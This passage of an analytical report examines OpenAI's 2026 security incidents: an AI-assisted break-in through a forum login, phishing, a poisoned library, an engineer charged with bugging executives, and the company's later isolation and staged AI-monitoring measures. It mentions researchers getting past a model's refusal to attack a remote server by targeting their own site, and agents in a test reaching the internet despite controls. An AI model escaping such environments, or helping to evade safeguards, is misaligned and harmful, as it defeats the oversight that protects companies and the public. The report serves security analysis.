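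All of this can be true. Codex normally copies a repository into a temporary workspace before starting a task (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds*, 2026). It could therefore have read some of the material to propose the change, even if none of the researchers looked at it.

The repository's contents matter more for the staff complaints. According to Deutscher, people familiar with the repository told the Wall Street Journal that it holds "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". 凤凰网's summary of the Journal article compares these to a recipe that makes the models run faster and more efficiently. The Journal's sources believed the model weights were elsewhere.

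OpenAI later told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work outside the monorepo. That is compatible with what the Journal's sources said, but if they are right, the monorepo still held a good deal of valuable know-how in July 2026, and one employee's account was enough to reach it. Their account is better evidence for the complaint about open code than anything in the Reuters article, because it describes an actual attempt to gain access. The Journal's sources are also anonymous, though, and "algorithmic secrets" is a loose term that could cover the methods for training a new model or only the tricks that make an existing one cheaper to run.

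It would also help to know the employee's job. An engineer who trains models may have had good reason to have access to this code, in which case only the login system was at fault. But if the employee worked on something like the payment page, the access would fit the staff complaint about unrelated projects.

It is also unclear whether Hacktron was the first to exploit the flaw, since an earlier intruder would presumably not have left their name in a documentation file. Rootxharsh and colleagues write that anyone who logged in to the forum before the fix could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts. It is not known how long OpenAI had been accepting forum tokens in this way, or how far back its review of the GitHub records went.

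### How much the AI model mattered

Most headlines were about Anthropic's Claude. Trent (2026) objects to this in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*. He argues that people chose the target and found the way in, and that a competent security team should routinely have prevented both the outdated image program and the login mistake.

Trent is right about the causes. With a stricter login system, the attack would have ended at the forum whichever model the researchers used. But he underrates how much the model sped up their work. On 23 July they tried an attack that Claude Opus 4.8 had helped write. It worked on their own copy of the forum software but failed on OpenAI's forum, which had a standard protection against such attacks. Anthropic released Opus 5 within a day. Plumb reports that the new model at first refused to write an attack on a remote server, so the researchers had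 it attack a Discourse site of their own, where it succeeded after four hours.

This changes how quickly a company has to install security fixes. A company that updates its software every month will usually be safe if attackers need several weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack, but not if they need four hours.

Pedhapati told the Journal that the team could not compare itself with serious attackers and was just three people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex, according to 张. He was being modest, since Hacktron AI's website lists serious flaws the company has found in products from Palo Alto Networks, GitHub and others. 凤凰网 also reports that the team had a special version of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offers only to qualified security professionals.

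Criminals may soon catch up, however. 张 cites the security company ThreatDown, which found accounts with similar AI access for sale on criminal forums from $800. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of another security firm, said that until last year only a few thousand people in the world could find flaws like these, and that AI agents now let less skilled people do it.

### The reward and the reports OpenAI dismissed

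On 1 September OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. In an accompanying comment, which rootxharsh and colleagues published, OpenAI said that its bounty programme explicitly excluded tests of the forum and that the reward was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side.

OpenAI had good reason to exclude the forum, because it can't give outsiders permission to attack a server that Discourse runs. But the rule also kept honest researchers away from a system through which attackers could reach employees' accounts. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI promises not to hold researchers responsible for break-ins that follow its programme's rules. If the forum was outside those rules, the promise may not have covered Hacktron's first step, and a more cautious team might have left the forum alone.

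The sum was also small for a route into a repository that reportedly holds algorithmic secrets. The publicity was worth far more to Hacktron, which sells security tests. A researcher without a business to promote would have less reason to spend days on OpenAI's systems, and a dishonest one could probably sell the route for more elsewhere.

The independent researchers in the New York Times article, who found bugs that exposed employees' internal communications, said OpenAI dismissed their reports at first. OpenAI says it acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times.

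"At first" suggests that OpenAI eventually changed its response, but the public accounts don't give the dates of the reports or say how long the researchers waited. Those details would settle most of the disagreement, because a two-day wait would be ordinary, while three months with employees' messages exposed would be hard to defend.

Some evidence favors OpenAI. In March 2026 Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, reported a flaw in Codex that could have exposed GitHub tokens. OpenAI fixed it, partly by tightening its controls on those tokens, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*. It also fixed the flaw Hacktron found within a day. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes the company working with outside researchers and offering them free use of its models for security projects.

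These examples are consistent with what researchers told the Times. BeyondTrust is an established company, and Hacktron could show that it was already inside. Hacktron's researchers also messaged friends at OpenAI on X to make sure someone knew. A researcher without friends there, or with a flaw that sounded less alarming, may well have waited longer.

A company could easily dismiss a report that turns out to matter. If Hacktron had reported only the flaw in the forum, the first person to read the report would have seen a problem with another company's server, outside the bounty programme, on a site that holds questions about how to use ChatGPT. Rejecting it would have been correct under the rules. To see the danger, the reader would have had to ask what else a forum login gives access to, and they might not have known enough about the company's systems to ask.

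The March flaw showed that Codex could be a way into companies' code on GitHub, four months before Hacktron used it as one. The two flaws were in different places, so fixing the first would not have prevented the second. But after March OpenAI had good reason to check every way of getting into an employee's Codex account.

### SweetSpecter's phishing emails

OpenAI's defences did better in 2024 against a simpler attack. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) describes how a group called SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user and sent staff customer support emails designed to phish them, meaning to trick them into opening harmful files or giving away passwords. The attachments contained software that could have taken screenshots and copied data from an employee's computer. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted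 and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes.

This only weakly supports the company's claim that it had invested in security. Phishing is one of the most common attacks, and a company that could not block a campaign like this would be in serious trouble. The statement Fiegerman quotes also covers only corporate email. Attackers can write to employees' private addresses, which OpenAI's filters do not protect.

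The attempt makes Aschenbrenner's worry about China look more reasonable. OpenAI thought the group was probably based in China, and the group evidently wanted to see what employees had on their screens. But the link to China is OpenAI's own judgement, and a group based there does not necessarily work for the Chinese government, which has repeatedly denied that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks.

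OpenAI disclosed the attempt in October 2024, in a regular report on its efforts to stop misuse of its products. Three months earlier, the Times had revealed the 2023 forum break-in, which OpenAI had kept from the public for more than a year. A company has more reason to announce attacks it blocks than attacks that succeed, so a list of announced attacks makes its defences look better than they are.

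### The TanStack incident

In the attack of May 2026, the intruders did get into OpenAI, though it was probably not their particular target. Someone had tampered with TanStack, a library of ready-made code that programmers at many companies use. This is called a supply-chain attack, because the attacker reaches companies through software they rely on and does not need to break into each one directly.

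A security issue with an open-source library affected two OpenAI employees' devices, according to the Reuters summary in ARY News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). The attackers took what OpenAI called limited credential material from code repositories. OpenAI said they took no other information or code, and that it had found no evidence that they reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

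OpenAI seems to have responded well. It immediately isolated the affected systems and temporarily restricted the release of new code, which would have made it harder for the attackers to insert harmful code into a product. It also began replacing its code-signing certificates, which Macs use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. An attacker who could sign software in OpenAI's name could pass off a harmful program as ChatGPT. OpenAI may have suspected that the attackers could do this, or it may have been taking a precaution.

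Losing even "limited" credentials can be serious. A single key may open an unused test server or a database, and the damage also depends on whether OpenAI cancelled the key before anyone tried it. OpenAI has not said what the stolen keys opened.

The theft also fits the staff complaints in a small way. The attackers found credentials in code repositories, and when more employees can access those repositories, attackers have more devices to steal the credentials from. But an engineer who needed the repositories for work would have been just as exposed to a poisoned library, so stricter access rules might not have made a difference here.

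OpenAI disclosed the incident on 13 May, within days of the attack on TanStack. It could hardly have kept it secret, because it had to ask everyone who used its Mac apps to update them. Customers did not have to install anything after Hacktron's test, and the public learned of that test from the researchers and the Journal.

### Why leaks of customer data are a poor guide

Customer data and research usually sit in different systems run by different people. Suppose a customer uses the same password for ChatGPT and an online shop, and a thief steals it from the shop. The thief can then read that customer's conversations, but not OpenAI's research. A hundred such thefts would harm customers, but they wouldn't show who inside OpenAI can open the training code.

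A break-in can also expose a company's technology without exposing customer data. The 2023 hacker took details of OpenAI's technology but apparently nothing about customers. For judging the staff warnings, the sentence about intellectual property in the TanStack story matters more than the headline that no user data had leaked. News reports often confuse the two kinds of breach. Digital Trends, for instance, followed its account of the 2023 break-in with a reminder that attacks on ChatGPT had often led to data leaks, as if these were further examples of the same failure.

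Counting leaks is also misleading because the public will hear of many more leaks of customer data than thefts of research, whichever is more common. Many countries require companies to report the loss of personal data, and customers may notice when someone has used their accounts. A company that loses a training method often has no duty to report it, and may not know about the loss.

Hacktron's test is an important exception. OpenAI's employees use ChatGPT and Codex for their own work and log in much as customers do. The flaw that could have let a thief read a customer's private conversations also gave access to the company's source code through an employee's account.

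## The recording device in the executive conference room

In October 2026, federal prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, of hiding an audio recorder in a room where executives met. The break-ins described so far were by people outside the company. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had not stood trial by early December and is presumed innocent.

### What the complaint alleges

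Most of the allegations come from a criminal complaint, in which the government gives its reasons for an arrest before the defence has had a chance to answer. The U.S. Department of Justice summarised the complaint in a press release of 13 October, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, Alfozan had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he was on a product team.

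On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and connected it to a USB port behind the television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and the company's relations with governments. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend those meetings, and that security cameras filmed him near the room on several dates before the discovery.

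Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) describes what allegedly happened next. On 5 October, five days after staff had found the recorder, a camera filmed Alfozan entering the room and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended in another room. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder. Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested him on 9 October and that OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

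Two later reports, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) and Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), describe the footage of 5 October as showing Alfozan planting the device, which cannot be right if staff had already found it on 30 September. A photo caption in Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) describes an attempt to retrieve the recorder. That fits the dates, but the complaint says only that he appeared to look behind the television.

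### How strong is the evidence that he planted it?

No published account mentions film of anyone installing the recorder, except for the reports that misdescribe the footage of 5 October. The case against Alfozan therefore seems to be circumstantial, though some of the evidence is hard to explain away.

Prosecutors allege that between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask how to build, test, hide and remotely access a recording device. On 27 and 28 September, someone allegedly used the same account to ask about a device with the recorder's MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of network hardware. OpenAI staff did not find the recorder until 30 September, so if the allegation is accurate, whoever typed those prompts almost certainly had the recorder or was setting it up. The second recorder, in Alfozan's bag, then connects him to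 the first.

The case against Alfozan is weakest on the chatbot account, which was his wife's. Prosecutors say it shared several identifiers with his own account, which could mean that he used both, or only that the couple shared a computer or an internet connection. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) noted that the press release does not mention any charge against his wife. William Pernik, one of Alfozan's lawyers, told the BBC that the defence would investigate "who was responsible". He may have been hinting that it was someone else, or just avoiding committing to a particular defence.

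OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated. According to Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, the company said that the device was designed to evade detection and that OpenAI had evidence of plans to place others elsewhere in the office. The prompts quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* suggest that the builder needed a lot of help. They covered saving audio to a memory card, encrypting the card, recording only when someone speaks, and listening live through a web browser. If the work really began on 24 September, someone made the device in about four days with a chatbot's advice, which suggests that equipment like this no longer has to come from an intelligence service.

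### The internal AI tool

Prosecutors also allege that before 28 September, Alfozan used a "productivity tool" to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars, and the locations of "leadership and exec" and of meetings with outside partners. Forlini describes the tool as an internal AI agent. BBC News dated the questions from 17 August to 16 September, according to Bot Mutiny. He allegedly asked in one where external partners usually met with OpenAI, and in another for that day's meetings in a particular room. According to the court filing described by AsiaOne, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

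Companies usually let such tools search only documents the employee could already open. If OpenAI did the same, Alfozan did not have to get around any restriction. But most employees would not know which of thousands of documents mention an executive's trip, and asking colleagues might seem odd. An AI tool lets them find those documents without knowing where to look or asking anyone.

The tool can also combine facts that are harmless on their own. An engineer booking a meeting has good reason to ask how many people a room holds and when it is free. Someone who also knows which room the executives use and when they meet can work out where to put a recorder and when nobody will see them.

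OpenAI could make this harder without ruining the tool. For example, it could show most staff only whether an executive conference room is free, and limit travel documents to the people who arrange the trips. Both measures would follow the principle of least privilege, and a product engineer would hardly notice them. Blocking questions about buildings and rooms in general would make much less sense, because new employees presumably ask them often.

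The questions evidently left records, since investigators could later date them. Nobody has reported that they set off an alert in the six weeks between the first question and the discovery of the recorder. Such an alert would have been hard to design because most of the questions look ordinary one at a time. A better trigger would be repeated questions about where executives are from someone who doesn't work with them, although this would also flag some curious or sociable employees.

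### One charge, and several that prosecutors have not brought

Alfozan faces one charge, under section 2511(1)(b) of title 18 of the US Code, of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. According to Bot Mutiny, the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors have to prove that he intentionally used or tried to use a device to record people who reasonably thought their conversation was private. They do not have to prove why he did it, that he learned anything valuable, or that he gave the recordings to anyone.

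Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in. It is therefore important to the case that Alfozan allegedly had no right to attend the meetings. Had he been a participant with a recorder in his pocket, this charge would probably have failed, whatever OpenAI's own rules were. (California has stricter rules, but this is a federal case.)

The accusations that have had the most attention, stealing trade secrets and spying for Saudi Arabia, would fall under different laws.

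| Offence | What prosecutors would have to prove, in outline | Maximum prison term | Charged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications | He used or tried to use a device to record private conversations | 5 years | Yes |
| Theft of trade secrets | He took valuable secret information to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing this would harm the owner | 10 years | No |
| Economic espionage | He took a trade secret intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | 15 years | No |
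| Acting as a foreign agent without notifying the attorney general | He acted in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control | 10 years | No |

Forlini reported that Pernik stressed that prosecutors had charged his client under "a general federal recording statute" and not with sharing trade secrets. This fairly corrects much of the coverage. Officials spoke of national security when they announced the arrest, but prosecutors could prove every part of this charge without mentioning Saudi Arabia.

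The narrow charge is also weak evidence that nothing worse happened, because prosecutors often begin with what they can prove quickly and add charges as they go through phones and computers. On 24 October, investigators were considering an economic espionage charge over a possible plan to share information with Saudi officials, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). Prosecutors in the same district have used the trade-secret law in another case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026) in that case lists one count of conspiracy and twelve counts of theft or attempted theft against three defendants. But nearly two months after Alfozan's arrest, nobody had reported a second charge against him.

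### The recordings, the uploads and the photographs

Prosecutors made much broader allegations in a motion of 25 November, writing that the evidence "strongly suggests" Alfozan recorded many meetings he did not attend. According to Focal News, investigators had found dozens of recordings, including at least one with representatives of foreign governments and many that might contain trade secrets. They had also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. Focal News was wrong about when the device was planted, so its details need some caution, but it quoted the motion directly on the main point.

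Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

If true, these claims are more serious than the original complaint. The October evidence indicated that someone had planted a recorder but might never have heard anything it recorded. Sorted transcripts would mean that he had the recordings and was using them for something. Uploading confidential files to a private account would be exfiltration even if nobody else ever saw them.

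OpenAI estimates that the recorder behind the television was in place for only about two days. It could have made dozens of recordings in that time if it started a new one whenever someone spoke, a feature the chatbot prompts allegedly asked about. Otherwise, Alfozan must have used another device, or used this one earlier, without OpenAI noticing. Focal News describes recordings from a period that ended in September 2026, which easily allows for the second possibility.

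The new claims do not contradict OpenAI's statement after the arrest that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That list does not include research documents, business plans or what people say in meetings. Forlini reported on 14 October that neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence of a leak. That no longer matches what prosecutors allege, though they have still not publicly accused Alfozan of giving anything to anyone.

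### Contacts in Saudi Arabia

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in frequent WhatsApp contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. According to WIRED's report on the filing, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), the royal was trying to recruit him for a planned AI initiative. In May 2026, the royal allegedly wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors interpret as agreement. He was also allegedly in touch with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

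Most of this is consistent with a job offer. Saudi Arabia wants AI engineers, and Alfozan was a Saudi engineer at one of the best-known AI companies. He had also become a partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm, in 2025, according to Forlini. It would be strange if nobody in the kingdom's technology circles had been in contact with him. Ortutay and Marcelo also reported an allegation that he told the royal he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, meaning that it had become his own. This sounds like someone thinking about his career, although someone waiting for his shares could also be spying on his employer.

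The pattern still looks bad alongside the alleged searches for executives' trips to Saudi Arabia and the alleged recording of foreign officials. A government negotiating with OpenAI would benefit from knowing what the company's executives said beforehand. An ambitious engineer hoping to be useful to a future Saudi employer would also benefit, even if no one had asked him for the recordings. No published message contains a request for OpenAI's secrets or an offer to supply them, and prosecutors have not explained why he wanted the recordings.

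### The defence

Alfozan's lawyers have said little in public about the recorder itself. Pernik called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked people not to jump to conclusions because of his client's nationality. The defence has mostly argued about whether Alfozan would flee, because the court had to decide that first.

Alfozan came to the United States in 2011 to study computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and also attended the University of California, Berkeley. He worked at Meta for five years and founded a start-up. He has been a permanent resident since 2020, and his lawyers said he was weeks away from becoming a citizen, with an interview scheduled for November.

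The arguments about his travel are more evenly balanced. Alfozan, his wife and their infant son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and prosecutors said he had been "mere days" from absconding. The defence replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the recorders were allegedly installed, and that the family planned to spend his roughly two-month paternity leave there.

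The date of purchase is good evidence that he did not book the flight in a panic after OpenAI found the device, but weaker evidence that the trip was unrelated to the alleged bugging. He allegedly began asking about rooms and executives on 17 August, so he could have bought the tickets in early September as part of the same plan. The citizenship interview would have fallen in the middle of a two-month stay abroad, though he could have flown back for it or moved the date. If he intended to attend, that is strong evidence that he was not leaving for good.

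His wife and son left the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought their tickets, which were in business class according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). A government may well help a citizen's family in such a situation, and the defence said his wife was willing to come back on a visa valid until 2033. But their departure showed that the family could get to Saudi Arabia quickly with official help, which was what worried the court.

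In a November motion for Alfozan's release, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft. The same admission, it said, covered the idea that Alfozan secretly worked for Saudi Arabia, which it dismissed as "speculation", according to CNBC, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors objected that the motion seemed to presume their investigation was complete, but the published parts of their reply contain no denial of the admission.

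This is the strongest point in Alfozan's favour so far, because prosecutors had already had more than a month to look for such evidence. But the account of what they said comes from the defence, and by "new" they might have meant that they had added nothing to what they already suspected in October. The admission is also consistent with their later claim that many recordings may contain trade secrets, since a recording of secret information does not prove that someone meant to benefit another company or country.

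### From jail to bond

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan to home confinement, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Alfozan had offered almost all his assets, about $1 million, but the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered in writing to cover the whole bail, whatever the amount. Tse asked whether the consulate's offer would hold even at $10 million and said it seemed like "a blank check", The Jerusalem Post reported. Bail works because defendants lose money if they flee, so it stops working if a government would pay them back.

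Tse changed course on 24 November and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to put up $500,000, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He also had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Fleeing would put his friends' money at risk as well as his own, although a government could in principle repay them all.

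In explaining the terms, Judge Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," and added that the government did not have one. Moon's article about the Dropbox uploads and photographs had come out hours before the hearing, so Tse had probably seen at least some of the broader allegations. The remark is a serious setback for the espionage theory, but it was about the evidence presented at a bail hearing, and Tse did not rule on whether Alfozan had planted the recorder.

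Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release. They argued that Alfozan had as little reason to stay in the country as when Tse first ordered him held. His lawyer replied that Alfozan was complying with all the conditions, Focal News reported. Under federal law, a district judge decides such a motion, so prosecutors were in effect asking another judge to reconsider the release. KQED reported that the hearing was due at 1 p.m. on 3 December. As of 5 December, press coverage did not make clear whether the judge had sent Alfozan back to jail.

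### Which staff warnings the case supports

The case has little to do with the best-documented complaint, that too many people could read OpenAI's source code. An employee without access to the code could also have put a recorder behind a television. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that Alfozan misused the code repository, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken code.

It fits better with the more general complaint that staff could find sensitive information unrelated to their work, though Reuters' sources were worried about projects and research documents, not executives' travel. The photographed files could be closer to their concern. If they were research documents that Alfozan didn't need for his job, photographing them would be an actual case of the misuse those employees feared.

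None of the reported warnings was about doors or meeting rooms. Some former employees were not surprised by the discovery, but their reaction reflects their opinion of OpenAI's security in general. It is not public how Alfozan allegedly got into a room he had no right to enter. If any employee's badge opened it, OpenAI had failed to apply a basic rule to one of its most sensitive rooms, a less ordinary failure than if he followed someone in or waited until the door was open.

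He allegedly returned on 5 October, five days after staff had found a bug in the same room. OpenAI was working with the FBI after the discovery and might have left the room accessible on purpose to see who came back for the device. If it didn't, leaving the room accessible looks careless.

OpenAI deserves credit for the rest of its response. Its own security team found the recorder in a routine sweep, about two days after the estimated installation, and many companies don't search their meeting rooms at all. It also had camera footage to review and worked with the FBI, which it had not told about the 2023 break-in. Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI's recent actions showed its security programme doing its job, and this was probably the best example available.

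That judgement could change depending on when the recordings were made. If they all date from the last days of September, OpenAI stopped an insider almost immediately, but if they go back months, he was listening to its executives while its sweeps found nothing.

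## What OpenAI changed in its security, 2024 to 2026

By the time Reuters reported on the staff warnings, OpenAI had been announcing security measures for almost two and a half years. The first was a board committee, and later ones included fingerprint scanners and software that monitors AI models as they run. The incidents of 2026 give some indication of how well these measures worked.

### The board committee and Paul Nakasone

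On 28 May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's processes. According to OpenAI (2024), the four directors leading it included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he was helping to review the company he ran. Matt Knight, then head of security, was also a member.

Paul Nakasone joined the board and the committee about two weeks later. He had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, so he knew from experience what foreign intelligence services can do, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) said it had to secure its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data. The announcement did not mention research know-how, which is what the hacker reportedly took in 2023.

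The committee finished its review in September 2024. Altman then left it, according to Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). The committee became independent, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024).

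In the same post, OpenAI said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation" and adding staff to its round-the-clock security teams. The post seems to be the earliest dated public evidence that OpenAI was working on the complaint about open access. Reuters' sources said staff had first raised security concerns before the end of 2022, almost two years earlier. OpenAI may have started dividing up information before it publicly said it was doing so.

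A committee can give employees a way to get a warning past management and can question executives about their priorities, but it cannot itself stop a theft. The committee's power to delay releases was of little use against the Hugging Face attack, which began in internal tests and came mainly from a model OpenAI did not plan to release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but it is not publicly known whether its members had looked at these tests or seen the two employees' emails.

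Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced in September 2026 that he was joining the committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Most of OpenAI's security measures are hard to judge that way because the company is the main source of information about them.

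### The tightening of 2024 and 2025

The Financial Times published the first detailed account of OpenAI's new internal rules in July 2025, relying on several unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises what they said.

The main change was "tenting", under which employees can work only on projects the company has cleared them for. The rule also covered conversations, so only staff with clearance could discuss o1, then code-named Strawberry, with the people developing it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. If everyone follows such a rule, an employee outside the project has nothing to leak about it, and a hacker who takes over that employee's account finds less. Access rules on files cannot achieve this alone, because employees also learn about projects by talking to colleagues.

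Tenting made it harder for teams to work together. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. An engineer who needed one result from a project had to get access to the whole project or do without. Over time, OpenAI cleared more people for only the parts they needed, which is closer to least privilege.

OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners at sensitive labs. These keep out people with stolen badges and can record who enters, but they don't stop an employee who has permission to enter. The company blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval, which makes it harder to send stolen files out, and cut some systems off from outside networks altogether. It also vetted staff more closely and hired Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at the data company Palantir, as chief information security officer.

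The evidence for tenting is fairly good, because OpenAI itself had announced something similar in 2024. The claims about the scanners and the isolated systems depend on the unnamed sources.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces part of the Financial Times article, says OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and DeepSeek did not comment. A person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode had made the company "much more rigorous". Design & Reuse's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025), which reposts another site's summary, says OpenAI denied acting in response to its competition, but it does not quote the denial.

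The DeepSeek episode is an odd reason to install fingerprint scanners, because distillation uses the answers that a model gives to its customers. Locked labs and tents would not have prevented it. OpenAI did add separate measures against distillation, and perhaps the episode made executives more afraid of Chinese espionage in general. US authorities had also warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data. OpenAI's security work had already begun before the episode, so DeepSeek can explain only why it sped up.

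A year later, the tightening was at best incomplete. In July 2026 Hacktron's researchers used one employee's account to reach the monorepo, which the Wall Street Journal's sources said held algorithmic secrets. If they were right, OpenAI had restricted access to some projects but left valuable know-how outside those restrictions. The same month, agents reached the internet from a test environment that had no approved internet connection. OpenAI had never said that the 2025 rules covered every system, so these failures may reflect gaps in coverage more than bad rules.

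### Isolation and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI first responded to the attack by restricting its own research. It stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then reviewed each piece of paused work to decide what could safely resume. The company also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

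When the work resumed, OpenAI required stronger barriers around any program that runs code written by a model. It rearranged its networks so that breaking into one system should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds even when nobody is using them. That would help against a human intruder too, since a stolen account would give access to less.

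The new monitoring system works in stages:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
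4. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The fourth step directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June 2026, when on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the hacking test could continue. Under the new rule, a test stops unless someone can show that the alert was mistaken. The rule still depends on tired people being willing to stop an expensive experiment at night.

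OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The extra checks use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor, which helps explain why a company trying to move quickly might not have wanted them everywhere. OpenAI says the wider changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI has kept adding to these defences. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing, and explained how the company used its strongest models to attack their boundaries. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November.

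It is less clear who now judges how dangerous a new model is. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI had assigned biological and cyber risks to separate owners and had not said who signs off on the assessments. Splitting the work could bring in more expertise, but someone still needs the authority to stop a launch.

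### Sottiaux and the reassigned engineers

Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, had taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said Sottiaux had moved a quarter of the production engineers to this work in August 2026. The Information called the reassignment temporary.

A product executive in charge of security can reassign engineers to fix a problem, as AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters article describes Sottiaux doing. Security teams often have to persuade busy engineers elsewhere to do it. But Sottiaux is also responsible for products, so he has a reason to favour a launch when it needs the same engineers as a security fix. Greg Brockman is in a similar position. He reportedly made many everyday security decisions, and by August he had also taken over the responsibilities of Fidji Simo, a senior executive who had stepped down.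 CNBC said this put him in charge of OpenAI's most important and profitable projects.

It matters a lot whether the transfer was temporary. A few weeks may be enough to clear a backlog of software flaws, but access rules need constant upkeep because people change teams and new projects start. If the engineers all went back to their products in the autumn, the permissions they had narrowed would gradually become too broad again.

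OpenAI has published more details about a recent security sprint, which may be the same effort. It called an internal "code red" and told staff that the sprint came before everything except critical business operations. More than 250 people worked on it, across more than 100 service areas. OpenAI has since turned the sprint into a permanent operation it calls the Defense Factory, in which AI agents do much of the work.

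The agents first list the company's systems and who is responsible for each, then search for flaws. They check whether each suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it in an isolated copy of the system. If it is, they assign it to a team and write a fix, which people review if the change is important. Finally, someone tests whether the fix works on the live system.

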